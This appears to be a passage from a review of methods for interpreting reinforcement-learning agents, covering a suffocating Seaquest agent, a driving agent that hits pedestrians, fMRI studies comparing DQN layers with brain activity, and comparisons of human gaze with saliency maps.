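The method's main Atari finding was the Seaquest agent that valued low-oxygen screens for every action and often suffocated. Its discount factor may explain this. The agent, a Double DQN, used 0.95 instead of 0.99. At 15 decisions a second, the weight of a reward would fall to 5% after about four seconds, compared with 20 seconds for DeepMind's DQN, which leaves little incentive to surface early. The agent also trained for two million steps, against DeepMind's 50 million, so the 2015 agent may not share its weakness.

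Rupprecht and colleagues confirmed another prediction in a driving simulator, using an A2C agent trained among careful pedestrians. When they generated screens that the agent assigned low values, they saw other cars and traffic lights but no imminent collisions with people. They suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people was bad. The agent ran over pedestrians in a version of the simulator where they stepped into the road without looking.

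### Brain activity during Atari games

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) used DQN as a model of human players in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*. Participants played three Atari games while an fMRI scanner measured changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small volumes of their brains, called voxels. The researchers used the activations of DQN's hidden layers to predict both the participants' behaviour and their voxel activity.

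*Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* reports a "striking resemblance" between the hidden layers and activity in a network of brain regions that links vision to movement. These regions extend along the dorsal visual pathway, which processes where things are and how they move, into the posterior parietal cortex. Cross and colleagues concluded that both systems emphasise task-relevant features and strip away irrelevant sensory details.

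In a simple model of this kind, the predicted activity of a voxel is a weighted sum of the network's activations:

predicted activity = β₁*h*₁ + β₂*h*₂ + … + β₅₁₂*h*₅₁₂

Predicting brain activity from a DQN's hidden layers has the same limits as probing those layers for a game variable. If a voxel responds to movement on the left of the screen, any network that preserves information about that movement could predict the voxel's activity. The match can count as evidence about what a DQN learned only if the trained network predicts the voxel better than both raw pixels and an untrained network do.

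The match also does not depend on similar skill. In the score table from Cross and colleagues, the six participants' Pong scores ranged from about −3 to 1.5, while the DQN scored 17.2. Six people are enough to look for a pattern that repeats across brains, but too few to estimate how much people differ. Similar representations of the screen are little evidence that DQN and people choose moves for the same reasons, or that DQN could cope with changes a person would find trivial.

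A later fMRI study of people playing arcade games, *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, compared three DQN-type networks with different designs and training methods. It reports similarities between the networks' internal features and the brain's, and parallels to the brain's hierarchical processing. Comparing several networks can show which changes in design or training improve predictions of brain activity, though a network that predicts better may still be a poor model of how people decide.

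### Human gaze and agent attention

Eye movements offer a more direct comparison with saliency maps, but a recording of a person's gaze only covers the screens that person saw, and agents often reach different ones. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) therefore trained networks to predict where people would look in six Atari games. For each game, it used 16 recorded trials for training and four for testing. It represented each gaze position as a blurred spot about as wide as the area a person sees sharply. The trained networks could then produce a human attention map for any screen an agent reached.

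This makes the comparison possible but adds a source of error, because the "human" map is itself a prediction. The prediction is least certain on screens unlike those in the recordings, and these may be where people and agents behave most differently.

Gaze and saliency also mean different things. People see sharply only near the centre of their vision, so they have to look around, though they can notice an approaching enemy without looking at it. DQN receives the whole screen at once. Its saliency map can match human gaze even when its strategy is quite unlike a person's. In Pong, the maps of agents that could not play without seeing their opponent still highlighted the ball, where a person would probably look.
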